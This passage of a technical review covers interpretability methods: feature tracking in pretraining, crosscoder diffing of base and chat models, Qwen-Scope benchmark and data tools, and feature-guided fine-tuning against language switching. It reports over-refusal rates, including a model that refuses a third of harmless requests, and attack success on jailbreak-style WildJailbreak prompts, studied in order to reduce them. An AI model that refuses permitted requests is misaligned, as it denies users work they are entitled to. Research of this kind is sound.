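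Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction afterwards was nearly perpendicular to its direction before, and it turned more slowly for the rest of training. Anyone matching features by direction across this point would therefore wrongly conclude that most of the old ones had vanished. Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction kept changing after its meaning had settled, and became stable only late in training.

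More complex features had a weak tendency to form later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts), and the correlation between these ratings and when the features peaked was 0.31. The order was clearer when Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to identify known types of feature. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that respond to a particular context.

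Loss falls quickly before step 1,000, although few new features are forming. Ge and colleagues explain this with word statistics. In this period, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss approaches the best value that such statistics allow. They also estimated how the features share the activation space by computing for each one

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²,

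where d̂ᵢ is its direction scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others counts as one dimension. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, each of the five features counts as 0.4, which adds up to the two dimensions available. In Pythia, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, and reached about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues conclude that the initial features get squeezed together to make room for the new ones.

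A feature's disappearance can also be an artefact of the dictionary. Three features in the largest crosscoder responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more such stages. Ge and colleagues call these cases rare and found them mainly among features that are active very often. A developer tracking only one of these features could still mistake its disappearance for the loss of an ability.

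### Which features matter for a task

To connect features with abilities, Ge and colleagues used attribution on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". They measured how much Pythia-160M preferred the correct verb form and estimated each feature's contribution to this preference at every checkpoint, using 1,000 examples per task. Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, became important later, and which of these contributed most changed between checkpoints.

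Ablation confirmed the selection. Removing a few tens of the top features was enough to disrupt performance, and in most tasks keeping only those features was enough to restore it. The exception was a task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing the top features also greatly reduced performance on this task, but the model couldn't do it with those features alone. All the tasks were simple enough for a small model.

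Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints, using models of about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. They measured a feature's effect on grammatical agreement at each checkpoint and divided it by the sum of the feature's effects at all the checkpoints compared, which gave each checkpoint's share. In Pythia, they compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it mattered mainly early on. A feature for plural nouns describing people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. A feature with hardly any effect can still have a large share at one checkpoint, so Bayazit and colleagues examined only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

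### From base model to chat model

Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so it may leave most features unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a crosscoder of 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared decoder norms, the features fell into three groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model and those specific to the fine-tuned model. The two model-specific groups each contained between 4,000 and 5,000 features, together less than 1% of the total.

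Shared features nearly always pointed in almost the same direction in both models. But in a few thousand cases the directions were unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing concept. Some features specific to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude was trained to have, but most features specific to one model had no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that such features tended to be active too often and on too many unrelated things.

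Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features assigned only to a chat model in fact exist in the base model as well. They studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and classified features by

½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The result is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal norms in both models, and 1 for one found only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues called a feature "chat-only" if it scored above 0.9, which means its norm in the base model is less than a fifth of its norm in the chat model. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 such features, but its L1 penalty caused most of them to be wrongly classified.

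The penalty can cause the crosscoder to misclassify a feature in two ways, the first of which is called complete shrinkage. In the earlier worked example, the penalty lowered the reading by 0.2. A strong contribution in the chat model stays above zero after that reduction, but a contribution of 0.15 in the base model falls to zero, so the crosscoder treats a feature that is weak in the base model as absent from it.

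The second way, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with a value of 1 and a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, before multiplying by λ. Two separate features, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The training loss is the same for both descriptions, although the second makes a shared concept look like one that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one feature for each model and both pointing in exactly the same direction.

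To detect these errors, they calculated the multiple of each chat-only feature's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates a shared one. To identify the cause of an error, they calculated the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the reconstruction error. A shrunken feature shows up in the reconstruction error, while a decoupled one is still in the reconstruction but represented by a different feature.

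### The corrected crosscoder

Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature values across a batch of text. This fixes the average number of active features per token but lets the number vary from one token to the next. Small contributions no longer shrink to zero, and two features for one concept now take up two of the limited places. When both crosscoders averaged 100 active features per token, most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test for being specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning or medical knowledge.

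Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. One was active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a value of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or missing information. Refusal features had different triggers. One responded strongly to a hostile remark about French people but was inactive on a question about how to build a bomb. This kind of distinction could help a developer find out why a chat model refuses too much.

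To test whether the features cause chat behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the distance between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. Adding all the features reduced this distance by 78% over the first nine tokens measured in a reply and by 59% over whole replies. Among the 3,176 features with the highest norm scores, adding the higher-scoring half reduced the distance over the first nine tokens by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered for chat behaviour.

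Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers. Minder and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention without a dictionary, using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output as close to the chat model's as the better half of the chat-only features did, or slightly closer. Swapping activations shows where much of the chat behaviour is stored, but only the features suggest what the stored information is about. The choice of text format also matters because it determines which markers the crosscoder sees. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided Gemma 2's official chat format because it often broke the base model, so its crosscoder may have missed features tied to the official markers.

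The corrected method still can't distinguish a new chat-only feature from an old feature that has become active on different text. It also leaves much of the difference unexplained, since over whole replies the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of its behaviour as the reconstruction did. Decoder norms need checking in other settings too. According to *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on crosscoders trained across layers, norms can be spread evenly over many layers when only one or two drive the feature.

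Developers can rely less on norms if they choose features by their effects. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained an L1 crosscoder on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model. It used attribution to select features that affect the model's use of the word "wait", regardless of whether each feature belonged to one model or both, and then tested them by steering.

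### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

If a base model's dictionary still works after fine-tuning, a team can train it once and use it on every later version of the model. Lindsey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and co-workers that SAEs trained on a base model often transfer well to its fine-tuned versions. Their own results on Claude 3 Sonnet point the same way, since the base and fine-tuned models shared over 99% of the features, and most of those kept their direction. A developer can also use the old dictionary to compare the two models by running the same prompt through both and looking for features active in only one.

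A dictionary can transfer well on average and still miss the concept a developer is looking for. It has no entry for a concept that first appeared in fine-tuning, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across loosely related features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a crosscoder becomes the better choice as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total computation, particularly in long reinforcement learning runs.

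A team could compromise by updating the base dictionary after each stage of fine-tuning, much as Xu and colleagues did between pretraining checkpoints. Each update would take little compute if it used one twentieth of the original training tokens, as theirs did. Their evidence comes only from pretraining, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the team would need to measure how well the updated dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations. It would also have to recheck the old labels, because a feature's meaning can change even if its number stays the same.

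### Comparison with loss curves and benchmarks

The pretraining studies described here used published checkpoints from finished runs, so the researchers could not change a data mixture or stop a run. Xu and colleagues call their method a tool for study, not an engineering framework for evaluation. Outside researchers mostly cannot study current models this way, because the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 did not publish their pretraining checkpoints. Companies could use their own checkpoints to follow features during a run, but they would need a reason to prefer this to the measurements they already make.

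Measurements that take less compute show much the same timing of changes. Bayazit and colleagues tracked Pythia-1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the rise came between steps 64 and 2,000, the same period in which Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form in two other Pythia models. Bayazit and colleagues used benchmark accuracy and the similarity of activations to choose the checkpoints for their crosscoders.

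Benchmarks are less informative once accuracy levels off. OLMo-1B's accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until the end of training at 3 trillion. Comparing average activations is enough to detect this change, and a crosscoder can help identify what changed. Bayazit and colleagues did not link these late changes to a fault or a better choice of checkpoint, so it is unclear whether they should matter to developers.

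If the developer already knows which concept to watch, a linear probe at each checkpoint is a strong alternative to tracking features. Ge and colleagues' check suggests that a probe would trace nearly the same curve as the decoder norm. Tracking features has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A useful test would be whether the features that support a skill form early enough to predict a later rise in its benchmark score. Ge and colleagues saw plural-noun features appear before the features for the intervening phrase, but they did not use them to make a forecast.

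The case for comparing models before and after fine-tuning is stronger, because a benchmark covers only the behaviours its designers thought of. Minder and colleagues found distinct triggers for refusal without specifying them beforehand, but did not use these to correct the model. Anthropic has since compared checkpoints this way when auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and OpenAI has used features to investigate misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning.

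## Choosing benchmarks and building training data with Qwen-Scope

Between training runs, developers decide which benchmarks to use, which texts to filter out and which examples to add. The Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026 to support all three decisions with one set of SAEs. The release contains 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models. Five of the models are dense, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The team trained the SAEs on samples of its own pretraining data. Six of the seven models are base models, so developers who want to study their chat versions have to assume that the SAEs still work after fine-tuning.

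### Finding repetitive benchmarks

Developers often run benchmarks to rank checkpoints, for example to see which data mixture produced the better model. Many questions add little to the ranking. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two maths problems, one about the percentage of blue spools of thread and the other about the percentage of red socks. Both require the same calculation, so a model that solves one will usually solve the other.

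The direct way to measure this redundancy is to score many models on the full benchmark and on random subsets of it, then compare the rankings. The Qwen team used Kendall's τ for the comparison. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, and (τ + 1)/2 is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order. If τₙ is the average agreement for subsets of n questions, a benchmark of N questions has a redundancy of

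R = (1/N) · Σₙ τₙ.

This requires every model's result on every question, which is the expense the team wanted to avoid. It therefore proposed a substitute based on features. For each question, it records the features active at the last token. The benchmark's footprint F is the set of features that at least one question activates. The coverage cₙ is the average share of the footprint that n randomly chosen questions activate, and the redundancy score is

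R̂ = (Σₙ cₙ) / |F|,

where |F| is the number of features in the footprint.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions that activate features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The footprint has four features. Each question covers three of them, so c₁ = 0.75. Two of the three pairs cover all four features and the third covers three, so c₂ is about 0.92, and c₃ = 1. The score is 2.67/4, or 0.67. If the three questions instead activated three features each, with no overlap, the footprint would have nine features, coverage would rise from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1, and the score would be 2/9, or 0.22. The calculation requires only one forward pass per question through a single model, without generating or grading answers.

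The team checked the substitute by computing both measures for 17 benchmarks of general knowledge, maths, code, multilingual ability and reasoning. The direct measure used 26 pretraining checkpoints that differed in training length and data mixture. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

Part of this agreement may come from benchmark size, because both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. If 200 questions of a given kind are enough to rank the models, they make up 20% of a benchmark with 1,000 questions but only 2% of one with 10,000. The larger benchmark therefore has a τₙ close to 1 for a larger share of its subset sizes. The feature score rises for a similar reason, since once new questions stop activating new features, each additional question still adds to the sum of the cₙ while |F| stays the same.

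A developer can count a benchmark's questions without a dictionary, but *Qwen-Scope* does not report how well size alone would predict the direct measure. Size can't explain all the differences in redundancy. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, is more redundant on both measures than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000 general-knowledge questions. SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy, with 26,529 questions on graduate subjects. The footprints therefore seem to add some information, but a developer can't tell how much without the size baseline.

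A high score also doesn't mean a benchmark is bad. The team points out that extra questions make a score less noisy, and recommends cutting them only when the aim is to rank models quickly during development.

### Comparing two benchmarks

Footprints can also help a developer decide whether two benchmarks test the same things. The share of benchmark A's features that benchmark B covers is

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|.

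MATH, a set of competition problems, covers 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's. MATH therefore has about six times as many features. This makes the 63% figure harder to interpret, because a benchmark with many features will include many of another's even if the two have little in common.

The Qwen team then tested whether benchmarks with similar footprints also give models similar scores. For this it divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, which gives the same result in both directions. Across the 28 pairs that eight benchmarks can form, this overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of the scores. Longer training improves results on nearly all benchmarks, however, so even unrelated benchmarks can have similar scores. The team corrected for this by using MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as a measure of general ability.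 If r is the correlation between two sets of scores, and M stands for MMLU, the corrected similarity of A and B is

(r_AB − r_AM · r_BM) / √((1 − r_AM²)(1 − r_BM²)).

If all three correlations are 0.9, for example, the corrected value is 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, so the correction removes about half of the apparent similarity. After this correction, the correlation between overlap and score similarity rose to 0.76.

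The team concludes that developers can drop GSM8K from a test suite that includes MATH and lose little information. But 37% of GSM8K's features do not appear in MATH, and *Qwen-Scope* reports no case where the team dropped a benchmark and still chose the same checkpoint. Developers who have already scored many checkpoints can also compare the scores directly. Footprints would be most useful for a benchmark on which no model has been scored yet, because low overlap with the existing suite suggests that it tests something new.

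### Filtering toxic text

As a second use, the Qwen team built a toxicity filter from a few features. It used a public dataset with about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages. For each language, the team used 4,000 texts to find features and 1,000 to test them, with each set half toxic and half clean. It ranked features by the contrastive method, but compared how often they were active instead of how strongly. Here, Δ is the share of toxic texts in which a feature is active minus the share of clean texts in which it is active. The team selected up to ten features with the largest Δ in a layer. The filter marks a text as toxic if any selected feature is active on any token. It has no weights to train, and a developer can trace every decision to a feature and a word.

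In English, the best layers of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + misses + false alarms).

A filter that catches 450 of 500 toxic texts and wrongly flags 50 of 500 clean ones scores 0.90. Using more than a few features helped little. Under the "any feature" rule, adding a feature can catch more toxic texts but cannot remove false alarms.

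Such a score can be much worse on real training data, where toxic text is usually rarer than in the test. If 100 of 10,000 documents are toxic, a filter with the same error rates would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged documents would be toxic. A developer might accept these errors if clean text is plentiful, but the wrongly flagged documents could include discussions of abuse or other material worth keeping.

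The reported scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test texts. This matters less because the team found they could choose a layer beforehand by taking the one whose top feature had the largest Δ, which was usually the best or close to it. Combining the top features of several layers mainly helped in languages where no single layer worked well.

Features found in English transferred well to several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. Features found separately in each language also overlapped more between related languages, and more in the middle layers. A developer therefore can't assume that an English filter will work equally well across a multilingual dataset.

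The method needs few labels. It kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over the 13 languages, when the team used only 10% of the data to find features. The team gives this as a reason to use features instead of training a classifier, but did not train a linear probe on the same labels for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the dictionary improved the filter.

### Writing safety data for missing features

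The third use starts by finding gaps in the training data. Developers teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples, but the examples may leave out rare kinds of harm. The Qwen team looked for these gaps in WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some written to get around a model's safety training. The team used a dictionary of about 65,000 features on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

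The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads each feature's label and rates its relevance to safety training. Features above a threshold become possible targets.
2. The team runs a sample of the existing safety data through the dictionary and gives priority to targets that no example activates.
3. A language model uses the feature's label to write a direct request, then disguised versions of it. It also writes the desired response, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a normal answer if it is harmless.
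4. The team keeps an example only if its request activates the target feature.

Synthetic data produced this way covered 99.74% of the target features. The same number of synthetic examples written without feature targets left a substantial share uncovered, as did sampling from the real data. The high coverage is partly built into the method, because the fourth step selects examples by the criterion used to measure coverage. Whether the fine-tuned model behaves better is a more important test.

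The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus different sets of safety data, then tested it on harmful and harmless WildJailbreak requests. The results from *Qwen-Scope* are in percent:

| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real examples | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
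| 120,000 real examples | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real examples | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-driven synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

Training on 8,000 safety examples with feature-driven data gave accuracy within one point of training on 120,000 real examples, and about six points higher than training on 8,000 real examples or 8,000 with random synthetic data. Accuracy here is 100 minus the average of the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests and the rate at which attacks succeed. The six-point gain comes entirely from fewer refusals. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the refusal rate was 14 points lower, which adds 7 points to accuracy, and the attack success rate was 2 points higher, which subtracts 1. Compared with random synthetic data, the attack success rate was 4 points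 higher.

The method therefore made the model less overcautious but no harder to attack. This is a benefit, since a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is hard to use, but the method was meant to extend refusals to rare kinds of harm. The team kept harmful and harmless examples in balance, so a larger share of harmless ones probably doesn't explain the result. It would have been useful to compare the method with collecting harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses and training on those, which requires no dictionary.

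The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Each row gives one result, and all the error rates are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 requests of each kind. With that many requests, a difference of 2 to 4 points in successful attacks could easily arise by chance, but a 14-point difference in refusals is unlikely to. The results were very close when the team used Gemini 3 Flash instead of older OpenAI models to write the examples, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on which model writes them.

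### Feature coverage beyond safety

The idea of writing examples for missing features came from *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers start with a large set of texts from the target task and find the task-related features that these texts activate. Feature activation coverage is the share of these features that the training data also activates. For each missing feature, a language model writes several texts from the feature's label. The researchers choose one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and show the model both as examples when asking for more. This covered more features than asking for texts directly.

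Li and colleagues compared the method with seven others that use language models to write training data, and it scored highest on all four tasks. In toxicity detection it scored 62.6, against 58.8 for the best rival and 39.0 for the starting model, on a scale where 100 means the classifier ranks every toxic text above every harmless one. In instruction following, 2,000 of the method's examples worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method called Magpie. The size of the advantage may depend on the settings. When the researchers varied the language model that writes the examples and the randomness of its output, the best toxicity score was 49.1, lower than six of the seven rivals scored in the main comparison. These runs may have used fewer examples per feature.

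They also tested whether coverage matters apart from the amount of data. They wrote 200 examples in total each time, covering 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Toxicity detection improved with each increase in coverage, while writing more examples for the same features helped only a little. This is better evidence for the value of feature coverage than the Qwen comparison, because the number of examples stays fixed as coverage changes.

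It is less clear that the method finds gaps in a particular model. Li and colleagues improved a Qwen2 model more with features from a Llama model than with features from Qwen2 itself. Many of the features correspond to familiar topics, such as burglary or cheating in exams. The dictionary may therefore serve mainly as a good checklist of topics. A checklist written by a language model would take less work to make and could be tested as an alternative. Li and colleagues did find that features worked better than clusters of ordinary text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). But part of that comparison treats the SAE's own features as the correct answer and counts any disagreement from the clusters as an error.

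The method also has limits outside topic-based tasks. After preliminary tests on maths and programming, the researchers warn that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning.

### Selecting examples from existing data

A developer with plenty of data can use the same idea to choose a varied subset instead of writing new examples. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, using a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version of their method goes through the examples and keeps each one that activates at least one new feature. Another keeps an example if its features don't overlap too much with those already selected.

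They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the selected examples and measured how often it followed all the checkable instructions in a prompt, such as using a keyword at least three times. Training on 3,000 examples chosen by the first version from the 70,000 in the WizardLM dataset gave a score of 34.8%, almost as high as the 35.5% for the full dataset. The best competing method, which chose examples with a variety of intention tags describing what the user wants, scored 30.9%.

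The advantage was less consistent on the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 examples. With 3,000 examples, choosing the longest instructions scored 30.3%, compared with 29.8% for the better feature method. With 1,000 examples, the feature method scored higher, at 26.8% against 21.6%. All the selections scored well below the 36.2% for the full dataset.

Length also makes the method's results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and its number of active features. They also sort the examples by instruction length before selecting any, so the method checks longer instructions for new features first. Part of the benefit may therefore come from length, which a developer can measure very easily. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (2026) separates the goals of selection more explicitly. Its method first tries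 to cover the main regions of the dataset, then looks for new features within each region, and also considers the quality of each example. It trains the SAE on representations of the prompt and response together, so that the features also reflect what a model would learn from the example.

### Searching data for unexpected patterns

The methods above all start with a known aim. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used features to look for patterns that nobody had specified. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary of 65,536 features and recorded each feature's highest value in each text. The texts can come from any source, including a closed model, because the researchers are studying the texts and use Llama only to compute the features.

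To compare two datasets, they counted how many texts in each one activated a given feature and looked at the largest differences. One test compared LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images as well as text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it came from. The features pointed to stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody". A language model acting as judge found these more often in LLaVA-Next's answers, by 8.6 percentage points. A benchmark score probably wouldn't reveal this kind of fault.

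The rival methods had a language model list the differences between pairs of answers, then summarized or grouped those lists. On average, Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with features, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much, based on the number of tokens processed. Using features saves the most when a developer compares many models, because each set of answers needs processing only once. The comparison used an existing dictionary, so it excludes training one.

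Features can also find texts that have a property without mentioning it. When the researchers searched for examples of a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that kept repeating itself. Features matched or beat the other search methods overall, but they worked best on chat data similar to the data used to train the dictionary. Combining them with ordinary embeddings worked better than using either alone.

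A third method looks for features that occur together more often than expected. If features i and j appear in shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the texts and together in a share pᵢⱼ, their normalized pointwise mutual information is

log(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ · pⱼ)) / (−log pᵢⱼ).

The score is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always appear together, even if both are rare. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because they are unsurprising. As a test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations, including Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method found the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

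They then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open chat model. Features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were associated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", a pattern that a language model searching the same data had missed. Using new prompts, they confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used it on some programming problems, while Meta's own chat version of the same base model never did. The sentence came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that wrote the training examples.

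In this case, unlike the others, a test of the model's behaviour confirmed what the researchers had inferred from the features about its data. Counting repeated sentences in the responses would probably have revealed the phrase too, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether removing the examples and retraining the model would have eliminated the behaviour.

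## Correcting faults in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Qwen-Scope

Rare faults can remain in a model after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT teaches the model to reproduce good answers but doesn't show it bad ones to avoid. RL penalizes bad answers, but only those the model produces during training. The Qwen team used features from *Qwen-Scope* to address two such faults, unwanted language switching and endless repetition.

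### What happens before a switch to Chinese

For its debugging example, the team used the English answer with stray Chinese described earlier, and fixed it by suppressing feature 6159 during generation. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied this fault in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They chose benchmark prompts whose answers should contain no Chinese, and counted the answers that contained any Chinese characters. Models from all three families sometimes switched to Chinese, most often in Thai and Arabic answers.

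The researchers found the features for each language by the contrastive method, comparing text in that language with text in others. They then measured the pre-activation pᵢ of the top Chinese feature over the tokens just before a switch. The pre-activation is the encoder's output before the sparsity rule is applied, so it can show a rise from −3 to −1, which the rule would hide by setting both values to zero. In all five models, the average pre-activation rose gradually before the first Chinese token. These averages come only from answers that did switch, so they don't show how often the feature rises when no switch follows.

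The researchers next tested whether the feature contributes to the fault. They subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction from the last layer's residual stream at the token before each switch. Larger subtractions prevented more switches, while subtracting an English feature had little effect.

However, the English feature may be a weak control. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) removed the top two features for a language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the German features made the model worse at predicting German and hardly affected other languages, but removing the English features changed almost nothing at most layers. A Korean feature, or a random direction of the same length, would have been a stricter control. The last layer also feeds directly into the choice of the next token. The test therefore shows that the direction promotes Chinese text, but not why the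 model drifted towards Chinese.

Wong and colleagues found evidence that a few features carry most of the information about a text's language. They collected the features that were active on every sample of text in a language, then discarded those that were also active on every sequence of random tokens. This usually left fewer than five features per language, and 100 sentences were enough to find them.

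### Training the feature to stay low

Suppressing a feature during generation adds work to every answer. Deng and colleagues also found that it took a large subtraction at the last layer, probably because earlier layers carry language features too, and large changes can damage other abilities. Their method, SAE-guided supervised fine-tuning (SASFT), instead trains the model to keep the features low. It adds a term to the SFT loss:

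L = L_SFT + λ · average over tokens of Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ − αᵢⱼ)

If the unwanted language is Chinese, the sum runs over the Chinese features, and the average covers training text in every language j except Chinese. The model can therefore still use these features when it writes Chinese. The researchers estimate the threshold αᵢⱼ beforehand as the feature's average pre-activation on text in language j.

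Suppose a Chinese feature averages −3 on Thai text. A Thai token with a reading of −1 adds 2 to the sum, so training pushes the reading down, while a token at −4 adds nothing. With a threshold of zero, neither token would add anything, and training would push the feature down only once it became active. On Qwen3-1.7B, 0.49% of answers contained unwanted Chinese with a threshold of zero, compared with 0.22% with the averages as thresholds. On Gemma 2 2B, the zero threshold raised the rate of switches to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while the averages lowered it to 0.22%.

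Deng and colleagues compared SASFT with two methods that need no dictionary. One applies GRPO, an RL method, after SFT and rewards the model according to the share of words in the right language. The other adds a penalty to SFT that lowers the probability of tokens from the unwanted language. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the unwanted language, after training on 210,000 examples.

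| Model and unwanted language | SFT | SFT and GRPO | SFT and token penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

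On the smaller model, SASFT reduced switches to Chinese by 73%, compared with 35% for the token penalty and 19% for GRPO. On the larger model, SASFT reduced them by 31% and the other two methods each reduced them by 27%, which leaves 66 faulty answers in 10,000 with SASFT and 70 with the others. The paper reports a reduction of only 14% for GRPO in this case, but its own rates imply 27%. It also reports 27% for GRPO on Korean, where the rates imply 49%. These errors make SASFT's lead on the larger model look bigger than it is.

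The full experiment made 30 comparisons across five models, three languages and two dataset sizes. SASFT more than halved the rate of the fault in 23 of them, and five of the other seven were for Chinese. GRPO did better than SASFT in two comparisons, Korean on Llama 3.1 8B and Russian on Qwen3-8B, but it was unreliable. On Llama with the smaller dataset, it raised the rate of switches to Korean from 0.37% to 0.95%. GRPO may be unreliable because it learns by comparing sampled answers, and fewer than one answer in 100 contains the fault.

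With a smaller training set of 110,000 examples, SASFT had mixed side effects on multilingual benchmarks. Compared with ordinary SFT, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test, but lowered it by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.9 points on MMLU and lost 2.1 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The rival methods caused changes of similar size, though the token penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's HellaSwag score by 8 points. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

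For Qwen3-1.7B, this looks like a good trade. The case is weaker for Qwen3-8B, where SASFT lowered switches to Chinese from 0.83% to 0.62% in the same setting. A developer would risk losing two or three points on two benchmarks to fix about two answers in 1,000. A simpler remedy might also be enough. Deng and colleagues detect the fault by checking each character's script, and a developer could run the same check on finished answers and regenerate the faulty ones. Deng and colleagues did not include this remedy in their comparison.

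### Why suppression does not suit repetition

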